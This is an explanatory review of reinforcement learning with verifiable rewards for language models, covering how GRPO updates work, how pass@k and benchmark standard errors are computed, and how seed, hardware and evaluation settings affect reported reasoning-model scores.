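# Seed variance, evaluation noise and spurious rewards in reinforcement learning results for language models

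## How reinforcement learning with checkable answers works and how it is scored

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training a language model on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The model writes an answer, a program marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes answers like the right ones more probable. Mathematics and programming suit the method best, because a program can compare a final number with a reference solution or run code against test cases. RLVR became widely known in January 2025 through *DeepSeek-R1*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition mathematics exam during this training.

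Researchers usually judge RLVR by the rise in a benchmark score. In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made that practice look less reliable by assigning rewards by coin flip instead of by correctness. The model still gained 21.4 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points when the same model received correct rewards. In October 2026, a review of the field, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), still listed three competing explanations and treated the question as open. If a gain that large can arise without any information about correctness, a higher score alone does not show that a model learned from its rewards. Apparent gains can also come from chance, an understated starting score, or test questions the model has already seen. Telling these causes apart requires some understanding of what the algorithm does and what the scores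 measure.

### One training step on one question

Most of the work discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward, and compares each answer's reward with that estimate. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the second network.

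A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can give different answers on different attempts. A GRPO step begins with G attempts at each question, called rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* and Shao and colleagues used 16.

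The checker then gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the reasoning that led to the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a geometry example in which a model wrote only the boxed number 40 and received full reward because 40 was correct.

Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than its group:

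Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are calculated over all G rewards in the group. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and earns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one attempt succeeds, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

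If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question has no influence on the update. When k of G rollouts are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the first update from that question equals this standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two directions of change in the model's parameters: the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely, minus the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. The standard deviation is largest when the split is even, so evenly split questions count most. Two common variants alter this quantity. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail and samples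 others in their place.

Unanimous groups are common in ordinary training. If a model solves a question with probability p, all G rollouts get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous about two times in three. Across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick put the overall rate at 44% for groups of that size. With coin-flip rewards, each rollout has a one-half chance of being rewarded however hard the question is, so a group of 16 is unanimous about once in 32,768 cases. Training on random rewards thus updates the model on practically every question, including those it always solves and those it never solves.

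### How the update changes probabilities, and what clipping does

In the last part of the step, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so as to increase the following quantity, averaged over the questions in the batch:

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D

Here oᵢ is rollout i and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens. The first sum runs over the G rollouts and the second over the tokens t within each. Aᵢ is the advantage, which is the same for every token of a rollout. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now assigns to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability it assigned when it generated the rollout. D measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy of itself (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the penalty for drifting. Shao and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

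The clip function returns ρ unchanged while it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a rollout with a positive advantage increases J until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, J stops growing and the token no longer contributes to the update. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering its probability increases J only until the ratio reaches 0.8. The limit is one-sided because J uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. If a token from a correct rollout has become less likely, the unclipped term applies and its full gradient still acts to raise the probability. Clipping does not prevent larger changes, because updates from other tokens can still move a probability past the limit.

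Because the limits are relative, they allow larger changes in the probabilities of tokens that are already likely. With ε at 0.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60% before clipping sets in, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) formalise this asymmetry in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, and it is central to a dispute over whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards.

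How much clipping matters also depends on the number of updates made on each batch of rollouts, which papers often report only in an appendix. The ratio starts at exactly 1, so clipping cannot act on the first update. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect. *Spurious Rewards* collected 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, 1,024 in all, and split them into groups of 128. This gave eight updates per batch, all on answers the model had written before the first update, so clipping could take effect from the second.

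The limits vary widely. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 for its first stage of reinforcement learning, which sets the upper limit on the ratio at 11 and the lower limit below zero, where it can never apply. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sets the upper and lower limits separately, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used that variant and also dropped the drift penalty. Two papers that report using GRPO may therefore have run rather different algorithms.

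### What the scores measure

The basic score is pass@1, the probability that one sampled answer is right, averaged over the questions of a benchmark. Sampling one answer per question gives a rough estimate. Averaging over k sampled answers per question gives a better one, which many papers label avg@k. The labels are inconsistent, however, and *DeepSeek-R1* averages 64 answers per question on one exam and 16 on another but calls both results pass@1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compiled the settings behind recent open models and found that the number of answers per question ranged from 1 to 64.

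Pass@k is a different quantity, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. One samples n answers, at least as many as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers of which two are right, pass@1 comes to 0.5. Those four answers form six pairs, and only one pair consists of two wrong answers, so pass@2 is 5/6, or about 0.83. The tempting shortcut of squaring the failure rate would give 0.75, and the 2021 paper shows that this shortcut is biased. The choice of score can change the impression a model makes: the code-writing model in that paper solved 28.8%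 of its test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

Training can also raise one score without raising the other. If a model goes from solving a question one time in ten to nine times in ten, its pass@1 on that question rises by 80 percentage points, but its pass@64 was already above 99% and can barely rise. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority-vote answers on two benchmarks but left pass@k unchanged. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had made correct answers more frequent among those the model could already produce, and had not added to its fundamental abilities.

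### The benchmarks and the models

Problems from mathematics competitions recur throughout this literature. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, supplies 30 questions a year, and papers refer to each set by its year. AMC'23 consists of 40 questions from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. With one attempt per question, each extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC'23.

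The third set, MATH-500, has 500 problems, each worth 0.2 points. It comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI project that moved 4,500 problems from the test portion of a larger collection called MATH into its training data and kept the other 500, selected uniformly at random, for testing. A gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 means about 107 more correct answers, far more than luck on a few questions could explain.

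The models come from a handful of families. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a general-purpose series, and Qwen2.5-Math is a version with specialised training in mathematics. Both include models with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Llama is Meta's series, used mostly at 3 and 8 billion parameters. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the training data, so researchers can check what a model was trained on. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations are smaller existing models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate text from its large reasoning model.

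These families overlap despite their different names. Of the ten models trained with reinforcement learning in the compilation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, seven started from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation and three from Qwen2.5-Math. The distillation was built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so all ten descend from the Qwen2.5-Math family, and any peculiarity of that family could affect all of them.

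Most of the disputed results of 2025 concern open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the best systems of late 2026. An obvious reason for using small models is that they take much less computing to train. One training run in *Spurious Rewards* took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or 192 processor-hours, whereas DeepSeek used about 101,000 processor-hours for R1-Zero. Findings from small models show what can go wrong in this type of experiment, but not how often it goes wrong with larger models.

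### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and in principle the same seed reproduces the same sequence of random choices. Papers on reasoning models use "seed variance" to mean variation across either evaluation seeds or training seeds. The evaluation seed fixes which answers a finished model samples during a test, so researchers who vary it are testing the same model several times. The training seed fixes the order of the training questions, the rollouts the model samples during training, and any random initialisation. Varying it requires repeating the training, which produces a different model each time.

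Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the evaluation seed, testing each of nine finished models with 20 seeds. Such repetition can measure a particular model's score very precisely, but it cannot show whether a second training run of the same recipe would have produced an equally good model, which readers need to know when a paper recommends the recipe.

There is good reason to expect some difference between runs, because a different draw of rollouts changes which groups are mixed and which answers get positive advantages. That changes the model, which then generates the next batch of rollouts, so small early differences can grow over many steps. Measuring their final size requires repeating the whole training run, which takes 192 processor-hours even in the small-scale setting of *Spurious Rewards*, whereas evaluating a finished model on AIME again requires only 30 more answers.

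## How much a benchmark score moves by chance

A trained model can score differently on two tests of the same kind because it samples its answers and because each test includes only some of the questions that could have been asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analyzes both effects for language models, using statistical methods that are routine in other experimental sciences.

### The standard error of a score

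Miller treats the n questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that population, p, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. Each answer counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent quantities add, so the total number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that total by n to get the score divides the variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

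SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and p. On a large benchmark, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Since p is unknown, researchers estimate the standard error using the observed score in place of p.

The standard error is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 9.1 percentage points for the 30 questions of AIME, 7.9 for the 40 of AMC'23 and 2.2 for MATH-500. Halving it takes four times as many questions. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, which is at most 3.2 points on MATH-500. The 21.4-point gain from coin-flip rewards is nearly seven times that. On AIME, the standard error of a difference can reach 12.9 points, so chance alone could easily produce a ten-point gain between two single evaluations.

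The 95% rule is also less reliable with only 30 questions, because it relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent quantities roughly follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that such error bars usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on small benchmarks. For example, a model that fails all 30 questions gets a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 9.5% would also fail all 30 about one time in twenty.

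Treating related questions as independent also underestimates the standard error. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may fail them all, so these questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP.

### Prediction noise and data noise

To separate the two sources of chance, let pᵢ be the probability that the model solves question i on one attempt. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single answer into two parts:

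p(1 − p) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first part is the prediction variance, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. The second is the data variance, which comes from questions differing in difficulty. The first equals p minus the mean of pᵢ², and the second equals the mean of pᵢ² minus p², so they add up to p − p². All of the variance is data variance if the model solves some questions every time and the rest never, and all of it is prediction variance if the model has a 50% chance on every question.

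Sampling K answers per question and averaging them reduces only the first part:

SE² = ( data variance + prediction variance / K ) / n

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation ten times on AIME 2024, sampling one answer per question each time. Its score averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The 30 questions stayed the same, so this variation is all prediction noise. The total noise is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or about 8.3 points. The squares of the prediction noise and the data noise add up to the square of the total noise, so the data noise is √(8.26² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points.

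With 64 answers per question, the prediction noise falls to 4.8/√64 = 0.6 points. The data noise is still 6.7 points, so the total is also 6.7 after rounding. Sixty-four times as much computing has cut the overall error by less than a fifth. The average of 64 answers measures very precisely how well the model does on those 30 problems, but a claim about mathematical ability also covers other problems of the same kind, and the average is a much less precise estimate of how the model would do on another 30 of those.

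Miller gives a rule for choosing K. If every pᵢ between 0 and 1 is equally common, the prediction variance is 1/6 and the data variance is 1/12. Compared with one answer per question, two answers then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. On true-or-false questions with evenly spread difficulty, greedy decoding turns every pᵢ into 0 or 1. This removes the prediction variance but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer is unchanged, but all of it is now data variance, which repeated sampling cannot reduce.

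### Comparing two models on the same questions

Papers on RLVR usually compare a trained model with its starting point, and both models take the same test. If the questions happen to be easy, both scores rise and much of the luck cancels in the difference. A paired comparison makes use of this by subtracting the two models' results question by question and calculating the standard error from those differences. For models A and B, with K answers from each,

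SE²(A − B) = ( variance of (pᵢᴬ − pᵢᴮ) + (prediction variance of A + prediction variance of B) / K ) / n

The first term is the paired data variance. It equals the sum of the two models' data variances minus twice the covariance between their expected scores on each question, so it is smaller when both models tend to fail the same questions. It would be zero if the difference between their expected scores were the same on every question. The prediction variances add because the models' answers are sampled independently.

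The AIME example shows how pairing and repeated sampling work together. Suppose two models both have the noise levels of the distilled model above, and their success probabilities have an illustrative correlation of 0.9 across questions.

| Comparison | Answers per question | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1 | 11.7 points | 22.9 points |
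| Unpaired | 64 | 9.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Paired | 1 | 7.4 points | 14.6 points |
| Paired | 64 | 3.1 points | 6.1 points |

Repeated sampling helps little while the data noise remains, and pairing does not remove the prediction noise. Using both reduces the standard error by almost three quarters, but a real improvement of five points would still usually go undetected on 30 questions. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions and with no prediction noise, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time requires about 969 questions. Pairing also requires the results for each question, so a reader who has only two published averages cannot use it.

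### Noise levels across 100,000 pairs of models

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the components of the noise on real models, whereas Miller had illustrated these formulas mainly with fictional ones. Wang collected question-level results from many benchmarks and made a paired comparison of every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For MATH-500, the data included about 1,000 answers per question from each model. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Wang used leaderboard submissions with one answer per task, which is enough to measure the total noise but not its components.

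On most benchmarks, the total paired noise, measured as the standard error of the difference between two models, was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of one model's score. Readers who lack question-level results can use this formula as a rule of thumb. For models that score around 50%, it gives about 3.9 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 problems, and 2.2 points on MATH-500. For two models near 28.7% on AIME, it gives 8.3 points, slightly more than the 7.4 in the table.

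Wang explains the rule by modelling question difficulty as a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. This distribution is U-shaped, so a model solves most questions either nearly always or nearly never. It implies a prediction variance of p(1 − p)/2 for each model, or p(1 − p) for two models together. If the data noise largely cancels, the total variance is close to the observed value. Wang acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete, because the rule also held in some low-temperature tests where data noise was larger than prediction noise.

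Wang's second finding, which has more practical consequences, is that paired prediction noise usually exceeded paired data noise. On MATH-500, the data component was typically less than half the size of the prediction component. It was about a sixth of the size when Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Repeated sampling is therefore very effective in a paired comparison, although it did little for the single AIME score. On HumanEval, the smallest difference that counts as significant fell from 11 points with unpaired single answers to between 2 and 4 points with pairing and averaging. RLVR experiments should benefit in particular, because a trained model is closely related to its starting point.

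Whether prediction noise or data noise is larger depends on settings such as temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same, as Miller's argument about temperature would suggest. Wang's data also come only from benchmarks that score answers for correctness, though benchmarks of this type include all the mathematics tests used in RLVR research.

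A more precise comparison can also detect differences of little practical importance. Wang compares a model that solves every question 60% of the time with one that solves every question 90% of the time. Averaging over enough answers makes the 30-point gap certain, but both models would approach 100% if they answered by majority vote over many samples. The same caution applies to RLVR when training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged.

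### Prompts, judges and repeated runs

The formulas so far assume a fixed test procedure, but whoever runs the test must choose the wording of the prompt and, for open-ended answers, a second language model to act as judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much error these choices add. Adding questions to the benchmark narrows the error bar but does not reduce this error, because every question shares the same prompt and judge. In a simulation with 2,000 comparisons from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, nominal 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time.

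In the April 2026 version of the paper, the usual standard errors were 43% too small for a safety-classification task and 57% too small for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A later revision gives 53 to 70% for safety and ideology tasks. These percentages do not apply directly to mathematics with checkable answers. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the variance in the safety task, and this source of variance is absent when a program compares final numbers. The MMLU figure also includes variation from the choice of models tested, which is irrelevant to the error in one model's score.

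Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, is closer to the RLVR case. The leaderboard's error bars covered only prediction noise, the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, and did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

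Prediction noise alone can still reverse a ranking. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) covers ten reasoning strategies, twelve models and six benchmarks, with each configuration run 30 times. A reasoning strategy here is a procedure built around a model, such as searching through several partial solutions. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of paired runs, so comparing a single run of each would have failed to show the better strategy ahead about 23% of the time.

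They also broke down the variance of individual answers. Shifts that affected a whole run at once accounted for only about 1%. Roughly a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after they controlled for the benchmark, the system, the question and the output length. Most of that remainder is presumably prediction noise, since it is variation between repeated attempts by the same system at the same question. The standard-error formula implies that the share for whole runs should be small, because independent luck on separate questions mostly averages out.

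Scores still varied between runs at temperature zero, in several cases more than at 0.7. Many of the models ran on commercial services, and some strategies include their own random steps, so the experiment could not isolate the cause.

### Rounding errors under greedy decoding

In a controlled experiment, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced one cause of chance variation in scores to arithmetic. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel threads, and the order of addition depends on the type and number of processors used and on how many questions they handle at once (the batch size). BF16, the usual format for running language models, keeps only 7 binary digits of the fraction, compared with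 23 in FP32, so it stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

Such errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from the paper, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one hardware configuration. Under another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, and every later token depends on the text so far, so one swap can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different final answer.

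Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve configurations that combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation built on Qwen, accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On MATH-500, the standard deviations were 1.04 and 0.12 points. More than 90% of that model's MATH-500 answers diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points on AIME in BF16.

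Rounding also affects tests that sample answers at random, but the evidence that it adds noise beyond that from sampling is weaker. The 7-billion-parameter distillation's AIME score, averaged over 16 samples, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six BF16 configurations. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single evaluations of the same model, which averaging over 16 evaluations would reduce to about 1.6. Ordinary sampling would therefore produce about the same variation. Changing the hardware seems to act much like changing the evaluation seed, even when the researcher has fixed the seed, and averaging over more answers reduces the variation from both.

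Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many answers and reporting error bars, or using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run. Full FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

### Why these error bars do not cover a second training run

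All of these calculations describe a model whose parameters are fixed. If p also varies from one training run to the next, the law of total variance adds another term to the variance of the score:

variance of p between training runs + ( data variance + prediction variance / K ) / n

The new term is not divided by n or K, so it does not shrink with a longer benchmark or more answers per question. As Wang points out, an evaluation seed gives each question its own independent draw, so chance errors tend to cancel over a long test. A training seed changes the model's parameters, which can raise or lower the chance of success on many questions at once.

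Evaluation statistics cannot predict how much the training seed changes a score. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and counted the pairs with significantly different scores. Evaluation noise alone would produce fewer such pairs than Wang found on nq, and more than Wang found on hellaswag. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks a measuring procedure by comparing two independent samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero by construction, which is not guaranteed for two training runs of the same recipe.

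## Published models tested again under one protocol

In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues repeatedly tested reasoning models that other groups had published. The numbers below come from the October 2025 revision of their study, which covers more than 50 models. They measured how much scores change when the tester varies settings that papers often leave unstated, then compared the models under settings chosen to be fair to each.

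### How much the settings change a score

The sensitivity tests used nine models: the DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, five models that other teams had made by training the smaller distillation with reinforcement learning, and two 7-billion-parameter models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Most scores are averages of ten runs each for AIME 2024 and AMC'23, and three runs for MATH-500.

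Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model 20 times, changing only the evaluation seed, and reported that scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure cannot be a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce one above 9.1 points. It is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Their table for three of the 1.5-billion-parameter models implies standard deviations of 5.2 to 6.3 points on AIME 2024, just under 5 on AMC'23 and about 1 on MATH-500. For the distilled model, averaging ten runs reduced the AIME standard deviation from 6.3 to 1.9 points, and averaging 30 reduced it to 1.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 runs on small benchmarks but used ten in their own comparison to save computing.

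Temperature had a larger effect, changing a model's average by up to 15 points as it was raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Averages also changed by up to 8 points with top-p, the other sampling setting, which restricts each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Some of this variation is noise, because an average of ten AIME runs still has a standard error of about 2 points. The highest of eleven such averages would exceed the lowest by about 6 points even if temperature made no difference. The best temperature also differed between models. It was 0.5 for Open-RS3 and 1.0 for DeepScaleR, although both were trained from the same distilled model. Using a single temperature for every model can therefore favour one of them, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning it for each.

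Limits on answer length lower scores by cutting off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens and concluded that reasoning models need at least 32,000. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) found that five reasoning models completed between 56% and 90% of their MATH-500 answers within limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and between 92% and 97% within 16,000.

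Scores also depended on the wording around the question. The distilled models and DeepScaleR did best with a mathematics instruction placed in the conversation format used in their training, and worst with the question alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, however, scored higher on MATH-500 after a passage of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text than after the mathematics instruction.

To test the effect of hardware, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters. AIME averages differed by up to 8 points for one of the Open-RS models and 6 for the 7-billion-parameter distillation. They then tried to remove the differences in three stages:

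- With identical software on two clusters of A100 processors, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.3% on one and 11.3% on the other.
- With deterministic settings switched on, OpenThinker2-7B scored 53.0% on A100 processors and 57.1% on the newer H100.
- In repeated tests on the same cluster with updated software, Bespoke-Stratos-7B ranged from 19.3% to 23.0%.

They describe the remaining variation of 2 to 5 points as irreducible, a stronger claim than these results support. If each score averages ten runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points in the first case, 2.2 in the second and 1.9 in the third. Each gap is about two standard errors, and five averages would typically span more than 4 points by chance. Much of the variation may therefore be sampling noise, which averaging over more runs would reduce.

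The last test compared two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, with three runs each. The 1.5-billion-parameter distillation scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. This 4.5-point gap is larger than the 1 to 2 points mentioned in the text, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

### Results on six benchmarks

The main comparison ran each model ten times on three small tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC'23) and three times on MATH-500, Minerva (science and mathematics questions) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). Each model had its own tuned sampling settings, and all ran on one type of processor. Hochlehnert and colleagues released the models' outputs and the software, which they packaged as a container so that others can reproduce the same environment on another machine. They urge other researchers to publish the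 same material and to use answer-checking programs that recognise equivalent expressions.

The table shows some of the average scores, in percent. A dagger marks an improvement over the starting model that was significant at the 1% level in the paper's test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC'23 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B (start)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 | 52.4 |
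| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 | 51.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3† | 76.2 | 87.8† | 55.5† |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 56.2 | 64.3 | 29.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 62.2 | 76.9† | 39.3† |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 62.2 | 76.5† | 39.3† |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 66.2 | 79.4† | 43.8† |
| Alibaba's Instruct version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 67.0 | 82.9† | 41.3† |
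| **Qwen2.5-7B (start)** | 8.0 | 3.7 | 35.8 | 59.7 | 27.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 59.5† | 83.9† | 47.6† |

Open-RS3 has the largest gap between published and measured results. Its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but the new average is 29.7%, one percentage point above the starting model. A score of 46.7% corresponds to 14 correct answers out of 30, so the original figure may come from a single run, although the compilation of published settings lists 32 answers per question. Even for a single run, it would be 3.7 standard deviations above the new average. A different test set-up, or choosing the best of several results, is a more plausible explanation than a lucky seed. DeepScaleR's score fell from a reported 43.1% to 37.0%, and the score of FastCuRL, which was trained from the same distilled model, fell from 43.1% to 36.3%. Both still scored well above that starting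 model.

Ordinary Qwen2.5 models gained much more. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 in the three recipes shown, and Open Reasoner Zero scored 24 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B. Chance cannot explain differences of this size on 500 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that Alibaba's Instruct versions often score as well, and suggest that instruction tuning on more mathematical data might be enough. But Alibaba also used GRPO to train its Qwen2.5-Math Instruct models, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

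### Gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting, meaning that it improves results on familiar tests more than on new ones. Their evidence is the drop in scores from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025. The starting models' scores also drop, from 28.7% to 22.3% for the small distillation and from 20.7% to 8.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a lower score on AIME 2025 is not in itself a sign of overfitting. It is more useful to compare each model's gain over its starting point on the two tests.

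The models differ widely on that comparison. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero's gain fell from 7.3 points to 0.1. The gains barely changed for DeepScaleR (8.3 to 8.0) and Open Reasoner Zero (11.7 to 12.0). LUFFY-Zero, also trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025. The results therefore fit a pattern of overfitting for some training recipes but not others. Where a gain disappeared, one possible cause is that the starting model's training data included the 2024 questions.

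With 30 questions a year, the difference between two gains is also very uncertain. LIMR's 10.0-point gain was not significant, which implies a standard error of at least 4.1 points. If its result on the 2025 questions is equally uncertain, the 10.9-point fall between the two gains is less than two standard errors. The paper's text describes the AIME 2024 gains from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math starting points as significant, but its results table marks none of those gains as significant for models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

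### Whether the failed gains were really zero

The study's best-known figure compares the average gains of several models on AIME 2024 with the spread of the distilled model's scores across seeds and sampling settings. All the gains fall within that spread, which, according to the caption, suggests that the methods do not significantly outperform the starting model. The spread shows how easily someone who tests each model once could be misled, but it is too strict a standard for averages, because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead is within the spread of single runs, but it is 3.2 times the standard error due to sampling in the difference between the two averages.

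The significance test behind the results table is better suited to the question. It is a paired comparison. With d standing for the trained model's lead on each of the n questions, Hochlehnert and colleagues calculated

t = mean(d) / ( std(d) / √n )

and asked whether t was large enough to reject the hypothesis of no improvement. With 30 questions and their 1% threshold, t must exceed 2.46.

The table marks STILL-3's 6.0-point lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 as not significant, although the lead would pass the threshold if judged against sampling error alone. The standard deviations of the two models' runs are 5.5 and 4.8 points, so sampling alone gives the difference between their ten-run averages a standard error of √((5.5² + 4.8²)/10), or about 2.3 points. The lead is 2.6 times that.

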